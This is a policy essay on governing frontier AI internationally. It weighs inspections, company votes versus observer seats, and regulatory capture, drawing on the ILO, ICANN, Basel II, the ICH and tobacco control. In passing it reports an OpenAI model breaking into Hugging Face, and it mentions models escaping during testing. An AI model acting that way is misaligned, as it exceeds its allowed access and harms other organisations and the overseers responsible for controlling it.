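Governments have accepted intrusive inspections when they gained enough from inspecting a rival. During negotiations on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States proposed inspections almost anywhere in either country. When the Soviet Union became willing to accept them, American officials worried about their own secret sites and settled for less. But they accepted Soviet inspectors outside a rocket factory in Utah in return for American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk.

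Industry can also push a reluctant government to join. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s, partly because countries outside it would face trade restrictions. Their trade association warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. AI companies have no comparable reason to accept inspectors unless an AI treaty restricts access to chips or markets for countries outside it.

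Governments also resist oversight because each fears slowing down while its rivals continue. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In September Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access to their laboratories. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought the fears were overblown.

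At the Security Council, Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast incident reporting. Amodei proposed systems that would let states evaluate and verify frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These requests are good evidence that the American government is not simply protecting its companies from rules they hate, but weaker evidence that the companies would accept a particular inspector. This is because a company risks little by asking for an agency that its government has promised to block, and because six days later OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord that let them police themselves.

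The incident channel between the United States and China is a more realistic starting point than inspections. Warning a rival about a dangerous fault reveals much less than opening a laboratory to inspectors, and both countries benefit if the warning prevents an accident. The channel also doesn't require either government to accept an international authority. If the warnings proved reliable, the two countries could agree to investigate serious incidents jointly and, later, to allow regular inspections.

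## Votes and observer seats for companies

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international standards in September 2026, but as guests they could not propose resolutions or vote on them. Some international bodies give companies permanent seats, and a few give them votes. An AI agency could do the same, perhaps in return for developers agreeing to inspections.

Four existing bodies show the range of roles companies can have. The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets labour standards, ICANN manages the internet's domain names, and the Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Kimberley Process certifies rough diamonds so that rebel groups cannot sell them to pay for wars. Companies have only observer status in the Kimberley Process, which is a right to attend, and usually to speak, but not to vote.

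| | Propose and speak | Vote | Block a decision | What binds companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO: employers | Yes | A quarter of conference votes | Only with allies, except in committees that need employers' agreement | National law, if the state ratifies |
| ICANN: domain companies | Yes | One of 16 directors, and seats on a policy council | Most new general policies | A contract with ICANN |
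| Global Fund: private sector | Yes | One of 20 board votes | Only with three other donors | Nothing, unless they sell to the Fund |
| Kimberley Process: diamond industry | Yes | No | No | National law and the industry's own promises |

### Employers' votes in the ILO

The ILO has 187 member states. Each sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so an employer can vote against the government of the same country. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) requires governments to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employer and worker organizations. If a government names only one of the two, that delegate may speak but not vote, so a government cannot strengthen its employers' position by sending no worker delegate.

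Individual companies have no vote. The United States Council for International Business describes itself as the sole representative of American employers, and companies such as Amazon and Walmart have worked through it.

Employers can suggest subjects for new conventions, but the ILO's Governing Body of 28 governments, 14 employers and 14 workers sets the agenda. The conference then needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a convention. If all 187 delegations cast all their votes, there would be 748, and 250 against would defeat a proposal. Employers would have 187 votes, so they would need 63 more to block it, or the support of 32 governments with two votes each.

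An ILO convention binds only the states that ratify it, and it reaches companies through those states' laws. The United States has frequently declined to ratify ILO conventions, as Dawn reports in *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers*, so American employers often help write rules that will not apply at home.

Employers have also stopped a convention without voting against it. In 2005 the conference voted 288 to 8 for a convention on work in fishing, but the vote failed because it was one short of the quorum of 297. ICSF's *A lost opportunity* (2005), by a group that supports small-scale fishers, explains that only votes for and against counted towards the quorum. Employers had abstained, as had the governments of the United States, China and Japan. Opponents would have needed 145 votes against the convention to defeat it openly. The conference adopted a fishing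 convention two years later by 437 votes to 2, according to Scoop's *ILO Adopts New Labour Standards For Fishing Sector* (2007). An AI agency could prevent this tactic by counting abstentions towards the quorum.

### What employers won in the gig-work treaty

Employers can lose a vote and still greatly change a treaty. In June 2025 they opposed a binding standard for gig work, with support from the American, Indian and Swiss governments, and lost (Human Rights Watch's *ILO Commits to International Standards on Gig Work* (2025)). They then spent a year negotiating the text. The conference adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026)). The American and New Zealand governments cast some of those eight votes, so very few employers can have voted against it.

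USCIB (2026), whose negotiator led the talks for global business, supports the treaty and lists what employers gained. Unlike EU law, the treaty does not require governments to presume that people who work through an app are employees. Its rules on management by algorithm are lighter than they might have been, and companies can protect commercially sensitive information.

Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* (2026), which takes the workers' side, reports that an earlier draft directly required platforms not to infringe workers' freedom of association and related rights. The final Article 14 instead requires each state to take appropriate measures so that platforms use automated systems responsibly. The practical loss is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier wording would also have depended on ratification and national law. But a government can more easily claim to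 have taken "appropriate measures" than a company can deny breaking a specific rule. AI developers with votes would probably seek the same kind of change.

It is hard to tell how much of this the employers owed to their votes. Several governments wanted a weaker treaty anyway, and platform companies could have lobbied them from outside. The votes did guarantee employers a place in every stage of the drafting.

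### The dispute over the right to strike

ILO Convention 87, adopted in 1948, protects the freedom of workers and employers to organize. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* (2026) reports that 157 states have ratified it. The convention does not mention strikes, but the ILO's Committee of Experts, 20 independent specialists who review governments' reports, gradually came to read it as protecting the right to strike, and had fully adopted that view by 1992. Employers had been objecting since 1989. They accepted that a right to strike exists, but not that this convention contains it or that the experts had authority to interpret the convention.

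The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes how the disagreement stopped part of the ILO's work. Every year a committee of governments, employers and workers chooses cases in which states may have broken conventions, and discusses them at the conference. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases about the right to strike. They and the workers could not agree on a list, so the committee examined no cases on any subject. It has since resumed examining cases, but has avoided the right to strike in its conclusions on Convention 87.

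The employers achieved this without winning a vote. The committee's list required agreement between employers and workers, so either side could block it. Governments that restrict strikes also benefited, because the committee no longer criticized them for it.

But the employers could not keep the question out of court. In November 2023 the Governing Body decided by 33 votes to 21, with 2 abstentions, to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion (ILO, 2023). The Geneva Observer's *Seized by the ILO, the International Court of Justice Will Rule* names seven governments that sided with the employers, including China's and Russia's. Those governments and the 14 employers cast all 21 votes against. The employers would have needed seven more governments to change sides. The Governing Body also declined to endorse a rival proposal to put a new standard on strikes before the 2024 conference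 (Nigerian Tribune, *ILO refers dispute on right to strike to International Court of Justice*).

On 21 May 2026 the court held by ten votes to four that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. It gave "great weight" to the opinions of the ILO's supervisory bodies, including the experts whose authority the employers had challenged. But it did not decide which strikes the convention protects or what conditions a government may impose.

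The opinion is not binding, and the Governing Body was due to consider its response in November 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) predicts that the argument will continue. Employers can now contest the limits of the right to strike rather than whether it exists.

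The employers lost on the main question, but their objections had already kept a supervisory committee silent on it for fourteen years. Even a two-year delay would span several generations of AI models. If an AI agency gave companies votes, it should therefore not require their agreement on which developers to inspect or which incidents to discuss.

### ICANN's contracts

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit company in California, and no treaty created it. It decides which general internet address endings, such as .com and .org, exist and which companies run them. Its board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight, groups of internet companies, engineers and users pick seven, and the chief executive has the last seat. The registries, which run the endings, and the registrars, which sell addresses to the public, together pick only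 one of those seven.

Government officials may not be directors. Governments instead give advice through a committee with more than 180 members. If they agree on their advice, the board can reject it only with 60% of its votes, which means ten directors. After rejecting it, the board must look for a compromise.

A dispute over the domain ending .amazon shows how much influence that advice has. Amazon, the retailer, applied in 2012 to run it. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its people. In 2013 the governments' committee advised ICANN to refuse the application, and ICANN did so the next year. Amazon took the case to an independent panel, which found in 2017 that ICANN's board could not defer to governments without a good reason of its own. In 2019 ICANN let the application go ahead, despite objections from the countries of the Amazon basin.

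ICANN's power over companies comes from contracts. A registry must sign one to run a general ending such as .org, and must then pay fees and follow ICANN's policies, including some that ICANN adopts later. ICANN can end the contract if the registry breaks it. In 2020 it refused to let a private equity firm buy .org's registry for about $1.1 billion, and the sale collapsed. Few registries would risk losing their contracts, because nearly every computer on the internet relies on the list of endings that ICANN coordinates.

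But the companies have a lot of influence over the policies. A new general policy normally needs at least a majority in each of the two houses of a council. Registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in one house, so together they can block most new duties on themselves. ICANN's board can act alone in urgent cases, but only for up to a year. ICANN also has much less power over national endings such as .uk and .cn, which are often run under arrangements with governments.

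Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would apply part of this model to AI. States, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation in a new organization. It would license the interfaces through which outside software uses high-risk models, possibly under a new top-level internet domain, .aiapi. A developer that broke the rules could lose its licence and its access keys. States could veto basic standards but not technical enforcement, and companies would help regulate the interfaces but could not define the risks alone.

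The comparison with ICANN fails because AI has no equivalent of the single list of internet domain endings. A developer could offer a model through an unlicensed interface, use it only inside the company, or publish its weights. Bayer acknowledges several of these gaps. The licence would also do little about models escaping during testing. To get ICANN's leverage, an AI agency would have to tie its contracts to something developers cannot easily replace, such as advanced chips.

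### The Global Fund's two blocs

The Global Fund's board has 20 votes in two blocs of ten. The donors' bloc has eight seats for governments, one for private foundations and one for the private sector. The other bloc has seven seats for developing countries and three for non-governmental organizations and people affected by the diseases the fund fights.

If the board cannot reach a consensus, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each bloc. With everyone present, that means seven of the ten members of each bloc, so any four members of one bloc can stop a decision. The private-sector member would need three allies among the donors to stop one. Donor governments cannot outvote the countries that receive the money, even if every company and foundation supports them. An AI agency could adapt this rule to guard against capture by requiring separate majorities in balanced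 chambers.

The private-sector seat is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Fund mostly decides how to spend money, and its business representative does not vote on safety rules for business. Some companies sell medicines or tests to the Fund, and its ethics rules require board members to step aside when they have a conflict of interest. A frontier developer on the board of an AI safety agency would have such a conflict in almost every important decision, so the same rule would leave it little to vote on.

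### Observers in the Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process began certifying diamonds in 2003, after rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone had used diamonds to buy weapons. Participating governments promise to give each shipment of rough diamonds a certificate and to trade only with other participants. Only governments make the decisions, although people often describe the scheme as a partnership of governments, industry and civil society. Governments decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, and a coalition of campaign groups are observers. They join working groups and visits to check countries' controls, and can suggest changes, but they cannot block decisions.

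As a result, the rules have hardly kept up with the abuses. They define conflict diamonds as those that rebel movements use to finance wars against legitimate governments. In 2008 Zimbabwean soldiers took over the Marange diamond fields and, according to human rights groups, killed some 200 miners. The definition did not cover Marange's diamonds, because the soldiers worked for the government. The Kimberley Process restricted exports from Marange for a time, then allowed them again in 2011. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped start the scheme, left in protest.

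Governments have tried several times to widen the definition. They failed again at a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, although the World Diamond Council wanted the change. The industry had a commercial reason to support a wider definition, since buyers may avoid diamonds they associate with killings.

Taking votes away from companies therefore does not guarantee strict rules. Giving the industry a vote would not have helped in Dubai either, because the governments that objected could still have blocked a consensus. An AI agency that worked by consensus would have the same problem whenever the United States or China objected, whatever status it gave developers.

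### The ILO formula applied to AI

Suppose 100 states join an AI agency that copies the ILO. Each state sends four delegates, two for the government, one for the AI industry and one for the public, which makes 400 votes. The agency proposes a rule requiring developers to admit international inspectors. The rule needs two-thirds of the votes, or 267, to pass.

| Delegates | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
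| Governments | 150 | 50 |
| Industry | 15 | 85 |
| Public | 95 | 5 |
| Total | 260 | 140 |

The rule fails with 65% of the vote, though it would have passed with 75% if only governments had voted. The industry's delegates needed help from only a quarter of governments to defeat it. They have no veto of their own, because even if all 100 of them voted against a rule, they would need 34 other votes to block it. But 17 governments could supply those votes, and companies of this size could manage to lobby that many, especially with the American government on their side.

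Frontier developers are based in very few countries, but the count includes an industry delegate for every country, as if each had an AI industry to represent. If eight of the 100 members had frontier developers, those companies could hold at most eight votes, or 2% of the total. The other 92 industry delegates would come from banks, telephone companies, software firms and local start-ups that mostly use other companies' models.

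The agency could instead reserve all 100 industry votes for the dozen or so companies that build frontier models. Each company would then have about eight votes, four times as many as the government of the United States or India. The ILO formula doesn't suit an industry with a few large companies in a few countries, because it depends on every member having employers and workers.

### Who would take the workers' place?

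Workers' votes are useful in the ILO because unions have members, elected leaders and a direct reason to oppose employers. In the gig-work negotiations, employers had to bargain with people who knew the subject equally well. The public affected by AI has no comparable organization.

Trade unions could fill some of the seats, since AI may replace their members. But a union of call centre workers might care far more about jobs than about a model escaping from a test. Developers' employees know the risks better, and more than 1,200 of them signed the July petition on pacing AI development. Many also own shares in their employer, so they could lose money if the agency delayed a product. Independent scientists have fewer such ties, though some depend on developers for funding or access to models. Consumer groups and safety campaigners are even more independent. A government can roughly tell which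 union is most representative by counting members, but nobody has a similar measure for these groups.

Some governments would also choose delegates who agree with them. The ILO already has this problem. Its delegate for Chinese workers comes from China's official union federation, which answers to the Communist Party.

Trager and colleagues propose a board that represents states with and without frontier AI, the technical community and civil society, and they name no seats for companies. Without company members to counterbalance, the public's representatives would not need to be as numerous or as well organized. The agency would still have to decide whether a scientist who works for Google can fill a technical seat.

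### Can a few developers represent an industry?

The largest developers would be the obvious choice for an industry seat, but other AI companies often want different rules. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their model weights private, so they could obey an order to withdraw a dangerous model. Mistral and Moonshot publish the weights of some of their models and could not recall copies that others have downloaded. A rule that every developer must be able to shut down its models would be a modest burden for OpenAI and Anthropic but could end an important part of Mistral's and Moonshot's business.

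Compliance costs also affect small firms differently from large ones. Suppose the agency requires an outside audit that costs $2 million. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20%. The large developer might even support a more expensive audit because fewer competitors could afford one.

Incident reporting also divides the industry, because one AI company can be the victim of another's accident. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have gained from a rule that forced OpenAI to report quickly. Hospitals and banks that buy AI might also want strict reporting, because they need to know whether a product is safe.

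Employers had similar differences over the gig-work treaty. USCIB was pleased that governments would not have to presume that platform workers are employees. The World Employment Confederation, which represents agencies that supply temporary staff, welcomed progress on classifying workers correctly but had hoped for more in other parts of the text (*ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work*, 2026). Both belonged to the same employer group, which had to negotiate as one. Large organizations usually have more staff for such negotiations, so a single AI industry seat would probably reflect the views of the richest companies. Separate seats for closed developers, open-weight developers, small firms and business users would give the agency a much better understanding of the industry's views.

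### Should developers vote or only observe?

In 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman made an influential case for including companies. They argued in *The AI Power Paradox*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that technology companies already exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital world, and that governments cannot control AI without bringing them into the negotiations. Suleyman was running an AI developer at the time and now leads Microsoft's AI division, so his companies would gain from the idea. That interest is a reason to separate the case for consulting companies from the case for letting them vote, although it does not make the argument wrong.

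Developers know the most about their models, and an agency that wrote rules without them would make avoidable mistakes. But it can get their knowledge without giving them votes. The ILO's constitution, for example, lets the conference add technical experts to its committees "without power to vote".

A vote might also make companies more willing to accept the rules. American employers' support for the gig-work treaty is some evidence of this, since employers had opposed a binding treaty only a year earlier. But they supported it after winning large changes, so the agency would have to expect weaker rules in return for companies' support. Companies sometimes cooperate without a vote. Developers answer to the EU's AI Office, for example, because they want to sell in Europe.

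Bremmer and Suleyman's strongest point is that companies control the technology. Only the developer can stop a training run at once, repair a faulty test environment or give inspectors a copy of the logs. This is a good reason to put duties on developers directly, perhaps by contract as ICANN does, but a poor reason to let them vote on those duties. Nuclear power companies control their reactors but have no vote in the IAEA.

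Votes for companies would also be hard to justify to the public. Citizens of a democracy cannot remove the board of OpenAI as they can a government that votes for a dangerous rule. Developers would vote on their own inspections, and could use their votes to delay a rival's model. If every frontier developer had a vote, the United States would in effect have several, because so many of them are American. China would probably refuse to join on those terms, or would insist on votes for its own companies, some of which the state has invested in.

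Observer seats are better than votes for companies if the agency can inspect or punish. Observers should have the right to see draft rules early, propose changes, and get a written answer when the agency rejects them. A developer should also be able to reply to findings about its own models, but should leave the room while the agency discusses them. Observers can still be very persuasive, and in some fields companies have had a larger role. Drug manufacturers' associations, for example, wrote technical standards jointly with regulators. A vote might be reasonable on narrow practical matters, such as the format of an incident report, where developers know what is workable and a bad decision would be easy to reverse.

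## How dominant companies have shaped international standards

Companies can shape international rules without a vote. Bank supervisors made every decision about the Basel II capital rules, yet the largest banks got much of what they wanted. Pharmaceutical industry associations helped found the body that writes the standards for testing medicines. Critics have accused both industries of regulatory capture, which means turning regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own.

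### How to test a claim of capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter test for capture than the one people often use, which is whether a rule suits an industry. Under the stricter test, anyone claiming capture should define the public interest in a way that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. They should also show that the industry sought the change and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry profits from a rule is not enough, because regulators may have made a mistake or the rule may also be good for the public.

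The public interest is the hardest part to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the aims of laws that a legislature has passed. For an AI agency, the equivalent would be the aims in its treaty.

Suppose an agency drafts a safety test that a model could pass by memorizing the answers. A developer who points this out, so that the agency writes a better test, has provided useful expertise. A developer who asks the agency to drop the test because it would delay a product is engaged in ordinary lobbying. If the agency agrees and is left with no good way to detect the danger the test was meant to detect, the lobbying has become capture.

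Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, regulation is worse than it should be but still better than none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rules or replaced them completely. Evidence of some capture is therefore not a reason to give up on regulation.

### How Basel II let banks estimate their own risk

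The Basel Committee divides up the supervision of international banks and also sets standards for bank capital. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks usually want to hold less of it so they can lend more and earn a higher return for shareholders.

The committee's 1988 accord required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, weighted for risk. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan, whether the borrower was solid or struggling. This gave banks a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, who pay more interest.

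Basel II, which the committee agreed in 2004, let large banks use their own models instead. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* lists the main inputs: the probability that a borrower defaults, the share of the loan the bank would then lose, and the amount outstanding. A formula turns these estimates into a risk weight. The table shows the formula applied to a €100 million company loan that matures in two and a half years, where the bank expects to lose 45% if the borrower defaults.

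| Rule | Estimated chance of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 accord | Not used | 100% | €8.0 million |
| Basel II | 1% | 92% | €7.4 million |
| Basel II | 0.25% | 49% | €4.0 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's chance of default from 1% to 0.25% cuts the capital it needs for the same loan by almost half. The lower requirement is reasonable if the borrower really is that safe, but the bank profits from a low estimate, and its supervisor knows less about the borrower than it does. A Cato Institute research brief explains that when Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, banks could choose between their own models and a more traditional method. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loan records and concluded that banks using models had systematically underreported risk.

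### Did large banks capture the Basel Committee?

Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, argues that dominant banks shaped the Basel II accord on bank capital. In 1999, the Basel Committee said the new accord should at least maintain the overall level of capital and make competition between banks more equal. Those aims provide a measure of the public interest, and the accord failed to meet them. A 2006 impact study projected that capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7% for banks using the most advanced models and rise by 1.7% for banks using the standard method.

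Lall attributes the result largely to the Institute of International Finance, a Washington lobby for large banks. A former chairman of the committee had co-founded the institute, and its managing director was a close friend of the chairman who oversaw most of the work on Basel II. The institute began pressing for banks to be allowed to use their own models in November 1997. Economists at the Bank of England found "significant hurdles" to using them, and the committee gave the idea only a few paragraphs in its first draft. By mid-2000 every member of the committee supported it. Small banks learned of the change from the second draft in 2001, when an executive of one of their associations found the approach "already set in stone". Objections from India, China and South Africa also came too late.

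Large banks won other concessions. The committee had proposed a 20% risk weight for top-rated securities made from bundles of loans. It cut this to 7% for banks using their own models but kept it at 20% for other banks. Securities of this kind caused some of the largest losses in the 2008 financial crisis.

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, used archives and interviews to study the same negotiations and reached a different conclusion. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the committee, but it did not always give them influence, and their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Young had found in an earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), that a campaign's success depended strongly on whether businesses disagreed with each other.

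Roman Goldbach's count of participants' proposals on Basel II provides some support for Young. International banks had 17 proposals adopted and 26 rejected, a success rate of 40%, compared with 62% for the committee itself. But the count gives every proposal the same weight, and winning the right to use their own models may have mattered more to the banks than all 26 rejected proposals.

Young also found that access was exceptional, which supports Lall's account of early access. The comparison also supports the claim that the accord favoured large banks over small ones, but not the idea that large banks controlled the whole negotiation. Lobbying probably caused much of this advantage, though regulators also had a legitimate reason to want capital to match risk more closely. Basel II looks like weak capture, since the public was probably still better off with it than with no capital rules.

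Later research suggests that banks also influence international standards through their own governments. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) used leaked records of the positions that five countries' regulators took on Basel II and its successor, Basel III. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading bank opposed it. Smaller banks had no such effect, even where they had a larger combined share of the market. The effect was strongest among regulators who had worked at large banks. Because the committee needed unanimity, disagreements often led it to weaken proposals. It weakened proposals on 11 of the 30 issues in the study.

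The 2008 crisis weakened the banks' position for a time. G20 leaders demanded tougher rules, and the banks' lobby warned that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output by 3.1%. The committee and the Financial Stability Board estimated a cut of 0.38%. Basel III raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5%, which Lall considers far too little. But Commain (2022) points out that it also included strict new regulatory tools that the industry had strongly opposed.

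### Drug companies as founders of a standards body

In April 1990 drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States met in Brussels and founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Each market had its own requirements, so companies had been repeating tests, which delayed medicines and used more laboratory animals. The six founders were one regulator and one industry association from each region. The industry's international federation also ran the ICH's secretariat.

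A guideline goes through five steps:

1. Experts from regulators and companies write a technical document.
2. The members agree on it, and the regulators turn it into a draft guideline.
3. Regulators consult the public in their own regions, and the experts revise the draft.
4. The regulators adopt the final text.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, publishes it as guidance. Companies may use another method that satisfies the law, but they seldom have a reason to.

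At the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for developing medicines, company experts work on a guideline well before patients or independent scientists are asked to comment. In 2015 the ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law, with its own secretariat and an assembly of members. It opened membership to more regulators and industry groups, and its new rules confirmed that regulators have the final say on guidelines. China's regulator joined in 2017. Patients' organizations can comment on drafts but are not members.

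One disputed guideline, E1 from 1994, recommends that about 1,500 people take a medicine before approval if it is for long-term use against a condition that is not life-threatening. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for a year. If a drug seriously harmed 1% of patients, but only after many months, there would be a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the 100 patients who took it for a year were harmed. If a million people then took the drug for a year, about 10,000 would be harmed.

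Ruben Duijnhoven and colleagues examined 200 medicines that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010, and concluded in 2013 that companies had tested drugs for chronic use on too few people to judge long-term safety. Their study is good evidence that the standard is too low, but not that companies lowered it. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed came closer to alleging capture in 2002, when they argued that ICH members had used the promise of faster access to new medicines to justify looser toxicology tests. Nobody has measured how many patients the looser tests harmed, if any.

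Common standards help patients get medicines sooner, because a company can use largely the same evidence in several markets. Larger trials would find more side effects but delay useful drugs. The benefits may not extend to poorer countries. The World Health Organization warned in 2002 that local makers of cheap essential medicines might be unable to meet ICH quality standards, even where the stricter standards did little to improve safety.

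### Company influence on AI rules

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines regulatory capture in American AI policy through 17 interviews with experts in government, research and civil society. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before governments had begun enforcing rules on general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

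Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control of information in 9. The high status of industry figures and influence through the media came up in 7 each. Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although public debate often focuses on that danger.

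Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy. The sample was small and included no current employees of developers, who could have described their employers' motives. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how much influence they have.

Companies now spend much more on lobbying. OpenAI's federal spending in the United States rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $720,000 to a similar amount. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. In Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, calculated in 2025 that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, a third more than in 2023.

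In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. They did not try to measure how much capture had occurred. They also describe how Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in the company. Such a career resembles the links between banks and their regulators, though it does not prove capture.

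Companies have also helped write the details of European rules. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that developers had better access than other groups to the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues repeat the criticism that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. These findings could meet two parts of the test for capture, but there is less evidence that company pressure caused the changes. The final code was still demanding enough that Meta refused to sign it.

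European standards bodies are writing separate technical standards for high-risk AI systems. EU law will presume that a company that follows them complies with the matching parts of the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that 55% of the responsible committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society. The work is badly behind schedule. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected some companies of deliberately delaying standards bodies, but nobody has shown that this caused the delay.

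### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

In both banking and medicines, the rules were highly technical, companies saw or wrote early drafts, few outsiders had the necessary expertise, and opposition was weak or late. Lall argues in *Timing as a source of regulatory influence* that companies with early access gain lasting influence when rules require knowledge that few people have. Regulators rely on those companies for help and are reluctant to start again after spending years on a draft.

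Frontier AI is at least as technical as banking, and its methods change faster. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, superior information and concentrated resources make companies more likely to capture AI regulation. Frequent revisions would give latecomers more chances to change a bad standard, but only if they could afford to keep taking part.

Developers' access to early drafts would depend on how governments designed the agency. Lall found that early access matters less when well-informed legislators must approve the final text. National parliaments would probably examine an AI treaty closely, but they would be much less likely to examine a later standard for testing models. Developers would have the best chance of influencing the agency unnoticed when it drafted such standards.

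Few organizations outside the AI developers have the expertise to evaluate frontier models, though METR and Britain's AI Security Institute do. Both depend on developers' permission, and an international agency would too unless it had its own right of access.

AI developers face much stronger opposition than banks did over Basel II. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. Developers also oppose each other. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards, while investors and executives at other companies were financing campaigns for lighter rules. If Young is right about conflict between businesses, these divisions make it harder for any one developer to capture an agency. Capture is easiest where developers' interests coincide, as they may on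 keeping training methods secret or limiting what inspectors can publish. When every major bank opposed a strict limit on borrowing in Basel III, the committee made it non-binding until at least 2018.

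## Protecting an AI agency from capture by the companies it oversees

Tobacco control and forestry have tried opposite ways of protecting rules from the companies that must follow them. The tobacco treaty requires governments to keep cigarette companies away from health policy. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives companies a third of the votes and divides the rest between environmental and social groups. An AI agency could copy parts of both, but it would also need protection in its everyday work, where companies can influence it without any formal role.

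### Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires the convention's 183 parties to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the industry. Governments had good reason to include it, because documents that American courts forced tobacco companies to release had shown that the industry secretly worked to undermine the WHO.

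The 2008 guidelines on complying with the tobacco treaty start from the premise that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable. Under the guidelines, officials should meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and then openly. They should refuse the industry's money, partnerships and voluntary codes, and treat state-owned tobacco companies like any other. In 2014 the treaty's members even refused observer status to Interpol, which had accepted €15 million from Philip Morris International.

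The guidelines are not binding, and governments have followed them unevenly. Gary Fooks and colleagues reviewed governments' reports in 2017 and found large gaps between the guidelines and what governments had done. In a 2023 index that campaign groups compiled for 90 countries, more countries had got worse than had improved. In 2010 the Philippines restricted officials' contact with tobacco companies, but an older law still gave the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco control.

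Excluding AI developers would be much harder. A health ministry can buy cigarettes and test them, but an AI agency could not study an unreleased model without the developer's help. The agency would also want models to be useful as well as safe, whereas a health ministry wants people to smoke less. The rules on openness and money would still work. Agency staff could talk to developers as often as they needed, provided they published a record of each meeting and accepted no gifts, grants or free computing.

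### The Forest Stewardship Council's three chambers

Environmental groups, timber companies and community organizations founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, after governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty. Its members sit in economic, environmental and social chambers, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from richer countries hold half the votes and members from poorer countries hold the other half. A proposal needs a majority in every chamber, so companies can block a rule but can't pass one alone.

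Forest Stewardship Council certification has had mixed results. Researchers reported in 2024 that certified forests in Gabon and the Republic of Congo had more large mammals than similar uncertified ones. A 2018 study of Mexico found no measurable effect on deforestation. Greenpeace International, a founding member of the council, left that year because it thought the label no longer reliably protected forests.

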